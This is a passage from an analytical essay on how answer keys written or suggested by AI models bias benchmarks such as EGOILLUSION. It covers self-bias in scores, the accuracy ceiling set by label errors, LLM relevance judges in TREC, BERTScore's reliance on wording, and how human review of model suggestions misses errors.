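Yoa and colleagues also calculate a bias index, which is the average accuracy of models from the generator's family minus the average accuracy of all the others. They report values close to zero without giving a unit. Their own accuracy figures, however, give very different results:

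| Family that made the test | Published index | Same formula applied to the published accuracies (points) | Change from the family's average gap on the other three tests (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | −0.53 | +13.9 | +6.4 |
| Gemini | −0.24 | −4.8 | −2.4 |
| Claude | +2.00 | −9.1 | −3.0 |
| LLaMA | −0.57 | +4.3 | +7.3 |

The third column is a poor measure of bias because it also reflects how good each family is overall. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for instance, averaged below 20% and pulled the Claude family down on every test. The last column allows for this by comparing a family's lead or deficit on its own test with its average lead or deficit on the other three. On that measure, two families did better on their own tests and two did slightly worse. These figures are rough because each family has only two to four models, but they do not support the conclusion that the advantage is near zero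 everywhere.

ATAD also selects questions in a way that works against self-bias. It normally keeps a question when the solver fails it, and in these four tests the same model wrote and solved the questions. The method therefore collects questions that are hard for the model that wrote them. This disadvantage could partly cancel out any advantage the model gets from shared errors.

Another of Yoa and colleagues' experiments fits this explanation. They made a test with Claude 4 Sonnet as the writer, Gemini 2.0 Flash as the solver and GPT-4o as the checker. Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy fell from an average of 58.9% on the four original tests to 54.6% on this one, the largest drop among the seven models they list. GPT-4o's rose from 56.0% to 57.6%, the only clear gain. Yoa and colleagues interpret these results as a sign of stability, and a single mixed test cannot settle the matter. But the solver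 lost most and the checker gained, as one would expect if each role has its own effect. EGOILLUSION did not select its questions by whether GPT-4o failed them, so ATAD's results provide little reassurance about it.

### GPT-4o's scores on EGOILLUSION

In EGOILLUSION, GPT-4o was an annotator model, a tested model and one of two judge models. Seth and colleagues report these accuracies, in per cent:

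| | Open-ended reasoning | Temporal reasoning | Hand-object interaction | Visual object identification | State change | Audio | Published average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80.1 | 86.5 | 84.2 | 88.4 | 91.1 | 86.3 | 86.1 |
| Gemini-Pro | 51.4 | 60.8 | 61.8 | 68.1 | 56.5 | 52.5 | 59.4 |
| MiniCPM | 57.3 | 47.3 | 66.9 | 69.5 | 58.4 | 50.1 | 58.9 |
| GPT-4o | 53.2 | 47.5 | 66.7 | 73.9 | 58.4 | – | 58.8 |
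| InternVideo | 51.4 | 64.3 | 65.5 | 60.8 | 51.7 | – | 58.7 |
| VideoLlama3 | 52.1 | 59.9 | 62.7 | 63.9 | 53.2 | – | 58.3 |
| LLaVa-NEXT | 50.1 | 58.4 | 64.1 | 56.8 | 61.9 | – | 58.2 |
| LLaVa-OV 7B | 51.2 | 67.5 | 62.9 | 58.5 | 50.3 | – | 58.1 |
| LLaVa-OV 0.5B | 51.2 | 64.5 | 61.8 | 60.5 | 52.4 | – | 58.1 |
| ImageBind-LLM | 55.2 | 65.6 | 61.6 | 52.9 | 51.6 | 52.2 | 57.3 |
| Qwen2.5VL | 50.1 | 67.3 | 54.6 | 56.3 | 51.1 | – | 55.8 |
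| VideoLlama2 | 56.1 | 38.9 | 40.2 | 41.2 | 56.8 | 52.6 | 47.6 |

GPT-4o has the highest score on visual object identification, 5.8 points above Gemini-Pro, but its own object lists may have shaped the answer key for this task. It scored only 47.5% on temporal reasoning, where the key presumably comes from the order of events in human narrations. Self-bias would produce a pattern like this. If GPT-4o and Gemini-Pro were equally good at identifying objects and their values of s differed by 0.7, as in the earlier example, wrong labels on about 4% of the 2,000 questions would account for the whole 5.8-point gap.

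But GPT-4o may simply be good at recognising objects. It also did best among the models on STATUS Bench, whose labels it had no part in making. MiniCPM, which had no role in making EGOILLUSION, has almost the same pattern of scores, with 69.5% on visual object identification and 47.3% on temporal reasoning. Whatever makes MiniCPM better at identifying objects than at temporal reasoning could also explain GPT-4o's scores.

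GPT-4o also does not lead on the questions where its lists should matter most. According to the paper's main text, these questions swap the handled object for a non-active one. GPT-4o scored 62.1% on them, behind VideoLlama3 (66.0%), LLaVa-NEXT (65.3%) and Gemini-Pro (64.9%).

This does not rule out shared errors, because on such questions they could lower the annotator model's score. In the washing-up example, GPT-4o wrongly listed a toaster. "Did the person rinse the toaster?" is easy for a model that detects no toaster, but GPT-4o, if it detects one again, faces the trap that the writer intended. The same mistake that earns it a point on "Is there a toaster?" could lose it one here. If a benchmark mixes both kinds of question, the two effects could offset each other and leave an unremarkable score.

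GPT-4o's temporal reasoning score is uncertain. In a second table, Seth and colleagues report that GPT-4o scored 59.7% on questions with a changed order of events. For the nine other models in both tables, the score on these questions is identical to the temporal reasoning score, so one of GPT-4o's two figures is probably a mistake. If 59.7% is right, most of its apparent weakness on temporal reasoning disappears, and so does much of the contrast that suggested self-bias.

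The overall ranking also depends on the averaging method. The published averages put Gemini-Pro ahead of GPT-4o by 0.6 points, but they are not simple means of the task scores, which would be 58.5% for Gemini-Pro and 59.9% for GPT-4o, which did not take the audio task. Over the five tasks that both models took, the simple means are almost equal, at 59.7% for Gemini-Pro and 59.9% for GPT-4o. Weighting those tasks by their number of questions puts Gemini-Pro ahead, by 61.1% to 60.2%. GPT-4o's lower published average is therefore not evidence that it lacked an advantage.

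Judging affects only the 1,000 open-ended questions. The two judges, GPT-4o and Gemini-Pro, also take the test, so they assess their own answers. MiniCPM scored highest with 57.3%, ahead of GPT-4o with 53.2% and Gemini-Pro with 51.4%, but the judges could still have marked their own answers too generously. Detecting this would require comparing their marks with those from people or a model outside the test.

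A controlled comparison could separate skill from self-bias. Gemini-Pro could list the objects in the same videos, and question writers could follow the same guidelines using its lists instead of GPT-4o's. If GPT-4o's lead on visual object identification stayed the same, skill would be the better explanation. A smaller lead would point to self-bias, and the size of the change would measure how much the two models gained from their own labels.

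## Why a correct answer can be marked wrong

If GPT-4o missed a half-hidden kettle when it listed the objects for the EGOILLUSION benchmark, the answer key may have "no" for "Is there a kettle?" A newer model that recognises the kettle and answers "yes" would then be marked wrong. Even when the key is accurate, a correct open-ended answer can lose points if a scoring program compares its wording with a reference answer that is phrased differently.

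### The ceiling

By the accuracy formula for yes/no questions, a model that makes no mistakes scores 1 − e, where e is the share of wrong labels. To see what happens as models approach that point, let u be the share of correctly labelled questions that a model gets wrong. As before, s is the chance that it is wrong on a question whose label is wrong. The formula then becomes

measured accuracy = (1 − e)(1 − u) + es

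As models improve, u approaches zero and the first term levels off at 1 − e. After that, a model can raise its score only by repeating the key's errors. With 10% wrong labels, five invented models would score as follows:

| Model | u | s | True accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, unrelated errors | 30% | 30% | 70% | 66% |
| Good, unrelated errors | 10% | 10% | 90% | 82% |
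| Perfect | 0% | 0% | 100% | 90% |
| Very good, repeats half the label errors | 2% | 50% | 93.2% | 93.2% |
| Annotator model, repeats all its label errors | 0% | 100% | 90% | 100% |

The key ranks the first three models correctly but puts the perfect model below the last two. A model that scores above 90% on this test must have repeated some of the label errors. If only 1% of the labels were wrong, the problem would appear only among models scoring close to 99%.

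### Is there a plateau on EGOILLUSION?

Label errors alone don't explain the low published scores on EGOILLUSION. People scored 86.1% on average. If none of their answers matched a wrong label, at most 13.9% of the labels are wrong, and a model that answered every question correctly would score at least 86.1%. Gemini-Pro, the best model in 2025, scored 59.4%, which is much closer to chance than to 86.1% because most of the questions are yes/no.

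The top five models finished within 1.1 points of one another, which can look like a plateau. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) describes an index of benchmark saturation by Akhtar and colleagues that is based on such gaps. The index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the first and fifth models divided by the standard error of that gap. Values near 1 mean that the leading models are statistically indistinguishable. With ordinary standard errors and 8,000 independent questions, EGOILLUSION would score about 0.14, which counts as low saturation. If its questions are equivalent to only 2,400 independent ones, as in the earlier example, the index rises to 0.55, which is moderate. The index does not show whether models have similar scores because they are all nearly perfect or because the test is hard for all of them.

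*EgoAVU* gives two later scores, from tests Seth and colleagues ran on Qwen2.5-Omni in February 2026. The model scored 56.3% before training on their enriched narrations and 60.4% after. Both versions have only 7 billion parameters and are far weaker than the leading models of late 2026, so we can't tell from these scores whether progress on the test has stalled.

### The same argument about search engines

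Researchers who evaluate search engines have argued about this ceiling in more detail. To compare search systems, they need relevance judgments, which are labels showing which documents answer each query. The US standards agency NIST has produced them for its Text Retrieval Conference, TREC, since the 1990s. Its assessors read a pool of the documents that the competing systems rank highest, and researchers assume that the rest are irrelevant. The labeling typically takes six contractors two to four weeks, so it is tempting to use a language model instead.

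In *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*, Soboroff (2024) argues against using LLMs to label which documents are relevant to a search. He reasons that "retrieval and evaluation are the same problem", because the search system and the labeller both predict which documents are relevant. Evaluation treats the labeller's predictions as the answer key and measures how well the system's predictions agree with them. A ranking gets the highest possible score when it puts every document marked relevant above every other document. If a better system finds a relevant document that the key marks irrelevant and ranks it near the top, its score falls. No system can therefore score higher than the key itself, and a new model that improves on the model that produced the key will score lower than that model does.

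An experiment that Soboroff and two colleagues published in 2001 shows how a key can penalise the best systems. When they replaced the human judgments with documents drawn at random from the pool, the best systems looked like the worst. Other researchers later explained that the random key favoured systems that retrieved the same documents as everyone else. The best systems scored poorly because they had found documents that the others had missed.

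Human judgments also limit how high a system can score, as Soboroff acknowledges. A second assessor, scored against the first, would get less than full marks. He accepts that limit because search engines are meant to serve people, so human judgment is the standard they should meet. His argument applies only partly to a question about a kettle in a video, because there the standard is the video itself. Anyone who finds the kettle can show that the answer key is wrong, whoever wrote it.

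Soboroff also concludes that model-made judgments can measure only systems that are worse than the state of the art at the time the judgments were made. The invented scores above support a weaker conclusion. Under that key, the perfect model could not outscore the annotator model, but it did outscore two others whose errors were unrelated to the key's. His conclusion is more convincing when the competing systems share the annotator model's errors, which he expects because developers build search systems from the same language models.

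He allows an exception for an annotator model that has information the tested systems lack, such as human judgments on the same queries. *Do MLLMs Understand Pointing?* (2026) describes an egocentric benchmark that partly fits this exception. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the questions, but for simulated scenes the simulator supplied the target object's exact name and a picture with a red box around it, so the answer key does not depend on the model's ability to recognise the object. GPT-4o had no comparable information about the background objects in EGOILLUSION.

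### The case for model judges

The main evidence on the other side comes from TREC's 2024 competition. In *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, Upadhyay, Campos, Soboroff and five colleagues (2024) compared NIST's assessors with UMBRELA, a tool that asks GPT-4o to grade each passage from 0 to 3. They ranked 77 sets of search results from 19 teams, once using the assessors' grades and once using UMBRELA's, on 27 queries that people had judged without help from a model.

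Kendall's τ (tau) measures agreement between two rankings as the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. Here it was 0.89, so only about one pair of systems in eighteen changed order between the two sets of labels. For single queries, the average τ was 0.55. Much of the disagreement about individual passages evidently averaged out over the 27 queries.

Upadhyay and colleagues conclude that model judgments can replace manual ones for ranking systems in this kind of competition. They also tried having people judge only the passages that GPT-4o had not rejected, with or without seeing its grades, but this did not noticeably improve the rankings. The assessors were stricter than GPT-4o. Of the passages it gave the top grade, they agreed on 263 and graded 384 one level lower.

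Sometimes the human assessor made the mistake. One query was about what Marius changed in the Roman Empire, and one passage described him accurately in a series of clues without naming him. GPT-4o matched the clues to Marius and gave the passage the top grade, but the assessor marked it irrelevant. A search system scored against the assessor's label would have lost credit for finding the passage.

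### Disagreement at the top

Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, object that easy comparisons account for much of the 0.89 figure. Almost any labels can separate a very bad system from a good one, but researchers usually want to know whether a new system beats the best existing ones. Among the top 20 systems, τ was only 0.51, so the two sets of labels gave opposite orders for about a quarter of the pairs.

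They also simulated what would happen if every team used UMBRELA to reorder its results before submitting them:

| Systems compared | τ, original results | τ, after reordering with UMBRELA |
|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Top 10 | – | 0.38 |
| Top 5 | – | −0.40 |

After reordering, twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 with UMBRELA's labels, but only 0.68 to 0.72 with human labels. Reordering also raised the systems' scores with human labels, so GPT-4o's judgments were informative. But those judgments greatly overstated how good the systems were once the systems had used them.

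The drop in τ is weaker evidence than the inflated scores. The best systems are close together, so a second group of people might also have ranked them differently, and the study had no second group for comparison. The τ of −0.40 comes from only ten pairs, three in the same order and seven in the opposite order. Chance is much less likely to explain the gap between 0.95 and about 0.7. The simulation is an extreme case, though, because the systems had the exact labels later used to score them.

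One team had tried a less direct version in the real competition. It set out to exploit the automatic scoring by ranking its results with GPT-4o, using a different prompt from UMBRELA's. Its entry came fifth under UMBRELA and 28th under the human assessors.

Researchers call this problem circularity. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023) raised it early and gave two possible replies. The annotator model might be too expensive to use as a search system, or it might have more information than the systems it is used to evaluate. The paper concedes that the first reply fails if a team uses the model only to reorder a few documents.

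Rahmani, Siro and colleagues (2025), in *Judging the Judges*, repeat the warning that using the same model to label documents and to rank them would strongly bias the judgments. Their co-authors include Clarke and Paul Thomas of Microsoft, whose work on labelling with language models UMBRELA reproduces. Rahmani and colleagues released 42 sets of machine judgments from a competition among eight teams. Many of the sets preserved the order of the search systems but differed in how high the scores were.

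Meng, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges*, measured the bias without giving any system the scoring labels in advance. They used each of eight re-rankers, programs that reorder search results, to judge all eight. Each tended to rate itself highest, followed by others from the same family.

Whether model judgments are good enough also depends on the measure. *NormasTCU* (2026), a study of searches in Brazilian Portuguese, found them too generous but still usable for comparing systems with measures that give more credit to relevant documents near the top of the list. They were inadequate for measures that only count the relevant documents among the first ten.

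EGOILLUSION is less circular than Clarke and Dietz's simulation because GPT-4o was tested without its own object lists. The point about close comparisons applies more directly to EGOILLUSION because its top four models have nearly equal scores.

### How BERTScore compares answers

A correct answer can also lose marks when every label is true, if the scoring depends on wording. The 2026 traffic challenge scored seven of its nine tasks with BERTScore, which measures how similar an answer is to a reference text. BERTScore uses a language model to turn each word or piece of a word into a list of numbers that represents its meaning in context. Precision is the average similarity between each word in the answer and its closest match in the reference. Recall is the average similarity between each word in the reference and its closest match in the answer. The final score is F1, the harmonic mean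 of precision and recall. The challenge rescaled it so that unrelated texts score around 0 and identical ones score 1.

Suppose the reference is "The white van ran a red light and hit the cyclist." The answer "The white van ran a green light and hit the cyclist" is false but differs from the reference by one word. The answer "A delivery vehicle ignored the signal and struck someone on a bike" could be true of the same clip but shares very little of the reference's wording. BERTScore would probably give the false answer a higher score.

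### What the traffic challenge rewarded

The challenge gave one reference answer per question. Kulkarni therefore trained two models for his winning entry. A 9-billion-parameter model learned to write timestamped evidence and reasoning before answering, while a 27-billion-parameter model learned only to reproduce the machine-written answers in the training data. On 490 free-text items from videos that neither model had trained on, the answer-only model averaged 0.496 and the reasoning model averaged 0.446.

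The answer-only model was three times as large, so the type of training may not explain its lead. Kulkarni also trained two 9-billion-parameter models in the same way except for the reasoning:

| Task | Scoring | Answers only | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | Exact match | 0.957 | 0.971 |
| Multiple choice | Exact match | 0.943 | 1.000 |
| Yes/no with explanation | BERTScore | 0.697 | 0.646 |
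| Open question | BERTScore | 0.443 | 0.462 |
| Scene description | BERTScore | 0.445 | 0.462 |

At equal size, the reasoning model was slightly better on two of the three free-text tasks. Those leads are small, given Kulkarni's estimate elsewhere that differences of up to about 0.016 can be chance. The answer-only model was clearly better only on yes/no questions with an explanation. It did slightly worse on the plain yes/no questions, where wording doesn't matter.

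BERTScore penalizes wrong verdicts only slightly, which helps explain this. The larger answer-only model sometimes answered with what usually happens, for example that a driver in a collision had run a red light. Its false verdicts scored 0.57 on average and its true ones 0.61. This 0.04 difference is smaller than the 0.05 that the smaller answer-only model gained over its reasoning counterpart on yes/no questions with an explanation. The two figures come from different sets of items, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that matching the reference's style can raise the score as much as getting the verdict right.

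When a language model rewrote finished answers to open questions, the score fell by 0.071 because the new versions lost details that matched the reference. In one example, the reference described only one of three vehicles, and an answer that described the same vehicle scored higher than one that accurately reported all three.

### Why checking the facts is not enough

People verified the answers in the challenge's test set. A checker can compare "A white van hits a cyclist at the crossing" with the clip and approve it. The approved sentence still has the annotator model's content and style. It mentions the van but not the two cars behind it, puts the collision first, and is short. A model trained on thousands of answers from the same pipeline has learned to write similar sentences, which gives it an advantage in scoring. Verification removes wrong labels, but this advantage would remain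 even if every label were correct. It would shrink if the checkers rewrote the references in their own words, or if the scoring compared facts instead of phrasing.

The size of the advantage on verified answers is unknown because Kulkarni compared the two models only on machine-written references. The verified test scored the combined system, in which a third model chose between their answers. Results from one set did not always carry over to the other. For scene descriptions, the set-up that scored best on his own validation data did 0.077 worse on the official test than the one he submitted.

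*EgoAVU* raises a similar question, because its training answers and its human-checked test come from the same pipeline. Seth and colleagues asked models to describe what happens in a given stretch of video. Training more than doubled Qwen2.5-Omni's score on two measures of word overlap, from 10.0 to 22.7 on METEOR and from 13.4 to 28.7 on ROUGE-L. The score from a judge model rose less, from 1.99 to 2.63 on a scale of 1 to 5. Some of the improvement in word overlap may therefore come from copying the style of the references. But the trained model also improved from 42.7% to 60.1% on yes/no questions about hallucination, where copying that style would not help.

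Marking open answers with a judge model makes the result depend less on wording. *Exploring Audio Hallucination in Egocentric Video Understanding* (2026) compared three scoring methods with human marks on 200 questions and answers. GPT-4o as a judge agreed with the human marks most often. Matching text strings and comparing numerical representations of meaning did significantly worse, especially for Qwen2.5-Omni, a stronger model that gives longer and more detailed answers. So these two methods are least reliable for the models most likely to notice something the reference omits.

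EGOILLUSION uses judge models to grade answers to its 1,000 open-ended questions, so differences in phrasing should matter less there than in the traffic challenge. But a judge that relies on the answer key can still reject a correct answer. If the video shows a kettle that the key omits, the judge may count a mention of the kettle as a hallucination.

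## What human review catches and misses

A person watching the video can often tell in seconds whether it shows a kettle, so benchmark makers who use annotator models usually add human review. How many errors the review removes depends on what the reviewers look at and whether they see the model's label before forming their own opinion.

### Where people enter EGOILLUSION

After the videos have been chosen, people work on EGOILLUSION at five points:

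| Stage | Who | Task | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Not stated | Correct the machine descriptions of background objects and sounds | None |
| Writing | Five graduate students | Write the 8,000 questions and answers | None |
| Reviewing | The writers and the researchers | Go over all the questions and answers together | None |
| Cross-checking | Expert reviewers | Verify 1,000 randomly chosen questions and answers | Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78 |
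| Taking the test | Three people who know computer vision | Answer the questions | 86.1% correct, with a correlation of 0.58 between people |

A reviewer who filters a list of objects can delete a toaster that isn't in the video. Catching a microwave that GPT-4o missed is harder, because the reviewer would have to search the footage for things that aren't on the list, which takes much longer. Filtering therefore probably improves precision more than recall, but "no" answers to questions about whether an object is present depend on recall.

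Seth and colleagues trained the question writers, reviewed their practice annotations and held weekly meetings about ambiguous cases. Five people wrote 8,000 questions in four weeks, an average of about 80 each per working day, or nearly six on each of 14 videos. In an eight-hour day that leaves about half an hour per video, enough to watch most of them several times. But the printed guidelines include no instruction to search the footage for a new object before writing "no". The researchers later went over every question with the writers, but don't say whether anyone watched the videos again.

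Seth and colleagues don't report how many machine labels people corrected at any stage. That number would set a lower bound on the error rate of GPT-4o's and Qwen2-Audio's lists and show how much the benchmark relied on its reviewers. If reviewers corrected one entry in five, a slightly careless reviewer could have left many errors behind.

### What the agreement figure measures

Krippendorff's alpha compares how often reviewers disagree with how often they would disagree by chance:

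α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

Krippendorff's alpha measures how much reviewers agree. It is 1 if they always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as expected by chance. Cohen's kappa is a similar measure for two reviewers, while alpha also works with larger groups and missing answers.

The same alpha can correspond to very different rates of disagreement. If two reviewers answer yes/no questions and each says "yes" half the time, they will disagree on 50% of the questions by chance, so an alpha of 0.78 means they disagreed on 11%. If they instead mark each listed answer as acceptable or not, and each accepts 95% of them, chance disagreement is only 9.5%, and the same alpha means they disagreed on about 2%. Seth and colleagues don't say which of these their reviewers did, or whether the reviewers saw the listed answer before deciding.

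Neither measure shows whether the reviewers are right. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (Thomas, Borchers and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from classroom research. Annotators who define "student engagement" as raising hands may agree almost perfectly and still miss every student who is quietly engaged.

A shared machine suggestion can have the same effect. Suppose a model labels 100 yes/no questions, half of them "yes", and gets ten wrong. Two reviewers see the labels and leave the correct ones alone, but each catches only half of the wrong ones, independently of the other. Compare them with two equally accurate people who label the questions blind, that is, without seeing the model's labels, and whose errors are also independent:

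| | Both see the model's labels | Both label blind |
|---|---|---|
| Errors per person | 5 | 5 |
| Questions on which they disagree | 5 | 9.5 |
| Alpha | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Questions on which both are wrong | 2.5 | 0.25 |

Reviewers who saw the labels have a higher alpha than blind labellers, but it is ten times as common for both of them to get the same question wrong. Discussion usually won't correct these errors, because the two reviewers tend to agree on the wrong answer. The difference would be smaller if blind labellers also tended to miss the same things as each other, such as a half-hidden kettle.

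### What the test-takers' answers suggest

The three people who took the test agreed less than the expert reviewers did. Seth and colleagues report a Pearson correlation of 0.58 for the test-takers. When yes/no answers are split evenly, this correlation is almost the same as alpha. If both figures were calculated from such answers, the expert reviewers would have agreed on 89% of the questions and the test-takers on 79%. The experts' training may explain the difference, but so would seeing the listed answers.

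The low correlation is also mildly reassuring about the answer key. On the yes/no tasks, weighted by number of questions, the test-takers' answers differed from the key 12.7% of the time. Whenever two people disagree on a yes/no question, exactly one of them differs from the key. If they disagree on 21% of the questions, both can differ from the key on only about 2%. Everyone would differ from the key on a label that people can easily recognise as wrong, so such labels should be rare.

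This is a rough estimate. A correlation of 0.68 would more than double it, and Seth and colleagues may have calculated theirs differently. The estimate also leaves out any error that the test-takers share with the key. If they overlooked the kettle too, they would have answered "no" and been marked correct.

### Confirming a suggested label

The ImageNet team, which released its large collection of labelled photographs in 2009, searched the web for pictures of each category and then asked crowd workers whether each picture showed an object in that category. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020), in *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, asked people the same kind of question about several possible labels for each picture. People often accepted more than one, even when the picture showed a single object. Someone asked whether a small terrier is a Norfolk terrier may well say yes, and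 may also say yes to "Norwich terrier". Asking people to confirm a label therefore lets through doubtful labels that they might never have chosen themselves.

ImageNet's workers checked web search results, while more recent experiments have tested how people respond to a language model's suggestions. Thomas and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wang, Kim and colleagues in which participants labelled short texts with no help, with a model's label, or with its label and an explanation. According to a summary by Megagon Labs, the company behind the research, the model's help made participants more accurate when its label was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Adding an explanation to a wrong label made no difference.

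This pattern does not appear in the overall results. Participants who saw both the label and the explanation were the most accurate at deciding how two sentences relate. On the other task, identifying the stance a text takes, the three groups did not differ significantly. A benchmark maker who looked only at average accuracy would conclude that showing the labels was harmless or useful.

### A more accurate key can be less fair

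Suggestions can distort a comparison between models even when they make labels more accurate on average. Suppose an annotator model gets 10% of the labels wrong. People who label without seeing its suggestions are right 85% of the time. People who see them are right 95% of the time when the suggestion is correct and 50% of the time when it is wrong. The annotator model and a competitor then take the test. The annotator model repeats all its earlier answers. The competitor is also 90% accurate, but its errors are unrelated to those in the answer key.

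| | Blind labels | Labels made with suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels in the key | 15% | 9.5% |
| Wrong labels that match the annotator model's mistakes | 1.5% | 5% |
| Annotator model's measured accuracy | 78% | 90.5% |
| Competitor's measured accuracy | 78% | 82.4% |

With the suggestions, the answer key has more than a third fewer errors, but the annotator model gets an eight-point lead over an equally good competitor. Blind labels make the comparison fair, although the key then has more errors.

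*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found this kind of inflation in an experiment with 410 annotators and more than 7,000 annotations. Annotators who saw a model's suggestions often adopted them, and the distribution of their labels moved towards the model's. They were no faster than annotators without suggestions, but they felt more confident. When the model was scored against the assisted labels instead of unassisted ones, its F1 rose by as much as 0.56 for some labels. The tasks were subjective, so people had more reason to defer to the model than they would when checking whether a video shows a kettle.

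### Which errors people catch

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) found in *Bias in the Loop* that the problem persists even when the task is factual. Their 2,784 participants each saw ten tables from company reports, each with a figure for the company's greenhouse gas emissions "according to the AI", and had to decide whether the figure was correct. The researchers had actually written the figures themselves to control the errors. They based the results on the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong figure.

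| Error in the suggestion | Participants who caught it |
|---|---|
| A misspelt figure, such as one with two digits confused | 82% |
| A real figure from the wrong year or category | 77% |
| A figure that broke the rules for what counts | 31% |

The rules were on every screen, but to catch the last kind of error, participants had to understand them as well as compare two numbers. The same difficulty affected one correct suggestion, which looked wrong to anyone who didn't know how companies report emissions from electricity. Only 21% of participants accepted it.

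Beck and colleagues also tried to change how carefully people worked. A bonus for the most accurate tenth had no meaningful effect, and neither did starting with three wrong suggestions instead of three right ones. When participants had to supply the correct figure for every suggestion they rejected, they rejected fewer suggestions, both right and wrong, so accuracy hardly changed. Participants with favourable views of AI accepted more wrong suggestions. The experiment can't show how many of the errors people would have made on their own, because everyone saw a suggestion.

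If a list of objects includes a toaster and the kitchen has none, a reviewer can catch the error by looking at the right frame. It is harder to catch an object that is present but wrongly listed as "non-active", such as a spoon that the camera wearer holds but the narrator never mentions. To see that mistake, the reviewer has to remember that "non-active" means nobody touches the object.

These catch rates show why a correction rate needs careful reading. If reviewers correct a share k of all labels and catch a share c of the wrong ones, the share still wrong is

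k × (1 − c) / c

A low correction rate may mean that the model was accurate or that the reviewers missed many of its errors. Suppose reviewers correct 6% of the labels and never spoil a correct one. If they catch 82% of the errors, 1.3% of the labels are still wrong after review. If they catch only 31%, more than 13% are still wrong.

### Evidence that suggestions can be safe

*Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021) comes closest to finding no harm. Among students labelling tweets, those who received suggestions agreed more with one another and were more accurate. They corrected many of the suggestions, most often by changing "Comment" to "Unrelated" (99 tweets). The paper concludes from the number of corrections that the students were not very susceptible to the model's errors.

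The gain in accuracy is good evidence that the suggestions helped on average. The number of corrections is weaker evidence, because it leaves out the wrong suggestions that the students accepted. Accuracy also rose in the worked example, so an average gain doesn't rule out the unfairness shown there. That unfairness matters less if nobody will use the labels to test the model that suggested them.

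A model can also help people find what they overlooked. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), annotators inferred facts about speakers from short sentences. For "This doesn't look vegetarian!", said in Italian, the model's output suggested that the speaker was vegetarian, which the human annotators had missed. For video, a model's output could similarly draw attention to the kettle behind the toaster. The annotators saw the model's output only after they had recorded their own first judgement. This order lets people use the output to find omissions, while the researchers keep a set of labels that it did not influence.

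A model's explanations are no substitute for the evidence itself. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2024) had people check factual claims with a model's explanations, passages from a search engine, or both. People relied too much on wrong explanations. Giving them arguments for both sides reduced this overreliance but did not make them significantly more accurate than people who used the search engine. Having both explanations and passages was no better than having the passages alone. An enriched narration is also a persuasive account, and the reviewer could watch the video instead.

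### What other benchmarks disclose

Some benchmark makers publish much more about their reviews than Seth and colleagues did for EGOILLUSION. *WorldReasonBench* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tests whether video generators can predict what happens next in a scene. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the questions and expected answers, and two trained auditors independently checked a random sample of about 300 of them, balanced across topics and question types. They judged whether each question was answerable, whether the listed answer was correct and whether it was the only plausible one.

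The auditors rejected 7.8% of the sample, with a 95% margin of error of about 3 percentage points. They rejected 11.4% of questions that depend on exact text or data and 5.3% of those about world knowledge. Of the rejections, 43% were for an ambiguous answer, 31% for several plausible answers and 18% for needing information from outside the picture. The team can use this breakdown to decide what to change in its prompts, although it is based on only about 23 rejected questions.

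The auditors' kappa was 0.78, the same value as EGOILLUSION's alpha. Because the auditors accepted most questions, this kappa means they disagreed on only about 3% of the sample. They saw the listed answers, so the real share of faulty questions could be higher than 7.8%.

Wu and colleagues rewrote or removed the rejected questions, but the audit covered a sample of only 300, so it doesn't support their statement that the released benchmark contains only questions that passed the audit or that people corrected. The benchmark has 436 test cases with five to seven questions each, or roughly 2,200 to 3,000 questions. If the unaudited questions are faulty at the same rate as the sample, about 150 to 210 faulty questions remain.

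*RPC-Bench* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models understand research papers, using questions drawn from exchanges between peer reviewers and authors. Language models split the exchanges into pairs of comments and replies and rewrote them as questions and answers. Two human annotators then revised all 15,682 questions and their answers in the validation and test sets, and two reviewers checked the results. Each annotator handled at most 80 questions a day, at five to six minutes each. At that rate, one person would need almost 200 days to go through them all.

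The team reports who produced the revisions:

| | GLM-4-Plus | DeepSeek-V3 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 29.20% | 52.15% | 18.65% |
| Answers | 11.99% | 22.48% | 65.53% |

Annotators may rewrite a correct answer to make it clearer or closer to the author's meaning, and may leave a wrong one as it is, so the 66% of answers they rewrote doesn't measure how often the models were wrong. The figures are a better measure of how much of the benchmark is in a model's words. People wrote about two thirds of the answers, so a tested model gains less by imitating the two models' style than it would if those models had written every answer. Most of the questions are still machine-written.

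Chen, Zhang and colleagues also report that reviewers removed 8.87% of the items because they were poor or could not be answered from the paper alone. Kappa for the decision to keep or remove an item was 0.81 among annotators and 0.85 among reviewers. The removal rate is closer to an error rate than the table is, but it leaves out items that people kept after correcting a wrong answer.

EgoAVU is the closest of these benchmarks to EGOILLUSION, since people reviewed enriched narrations of egocentric video. In its sample of 200 narrations, 21 were faulty, or 10.5%, with a margin of about 4 points. This is a useful estimate of enrichment's error rate before human correction, and it is many times higher than one would want in an answer key. However, the rate is for whole narrations, and one narration can contain a dozen correct details and one wrong one, so it does not show how many of the 3,000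 hand-checked test answers needed correction.

| Benchmark | What people checked | Published rate | What the rate measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| EGOILLUSION | Machine descriptions; all 8,000 questions, 1,000 of them a second time | None | – |
| WorldReasonBench | About 300 questions | 7.8% rejected | Faulty questions that auditors noticed with the answer in view |
| RPC-Bench | All 15,682 validation and test questions | 8.87% removed | Items too poor to keep |
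| EgoAVU | 200 narrations; all 3,000 test questions | 10.5% with errors | Narrations with at least one mistake |

### What a review needs to measure errors

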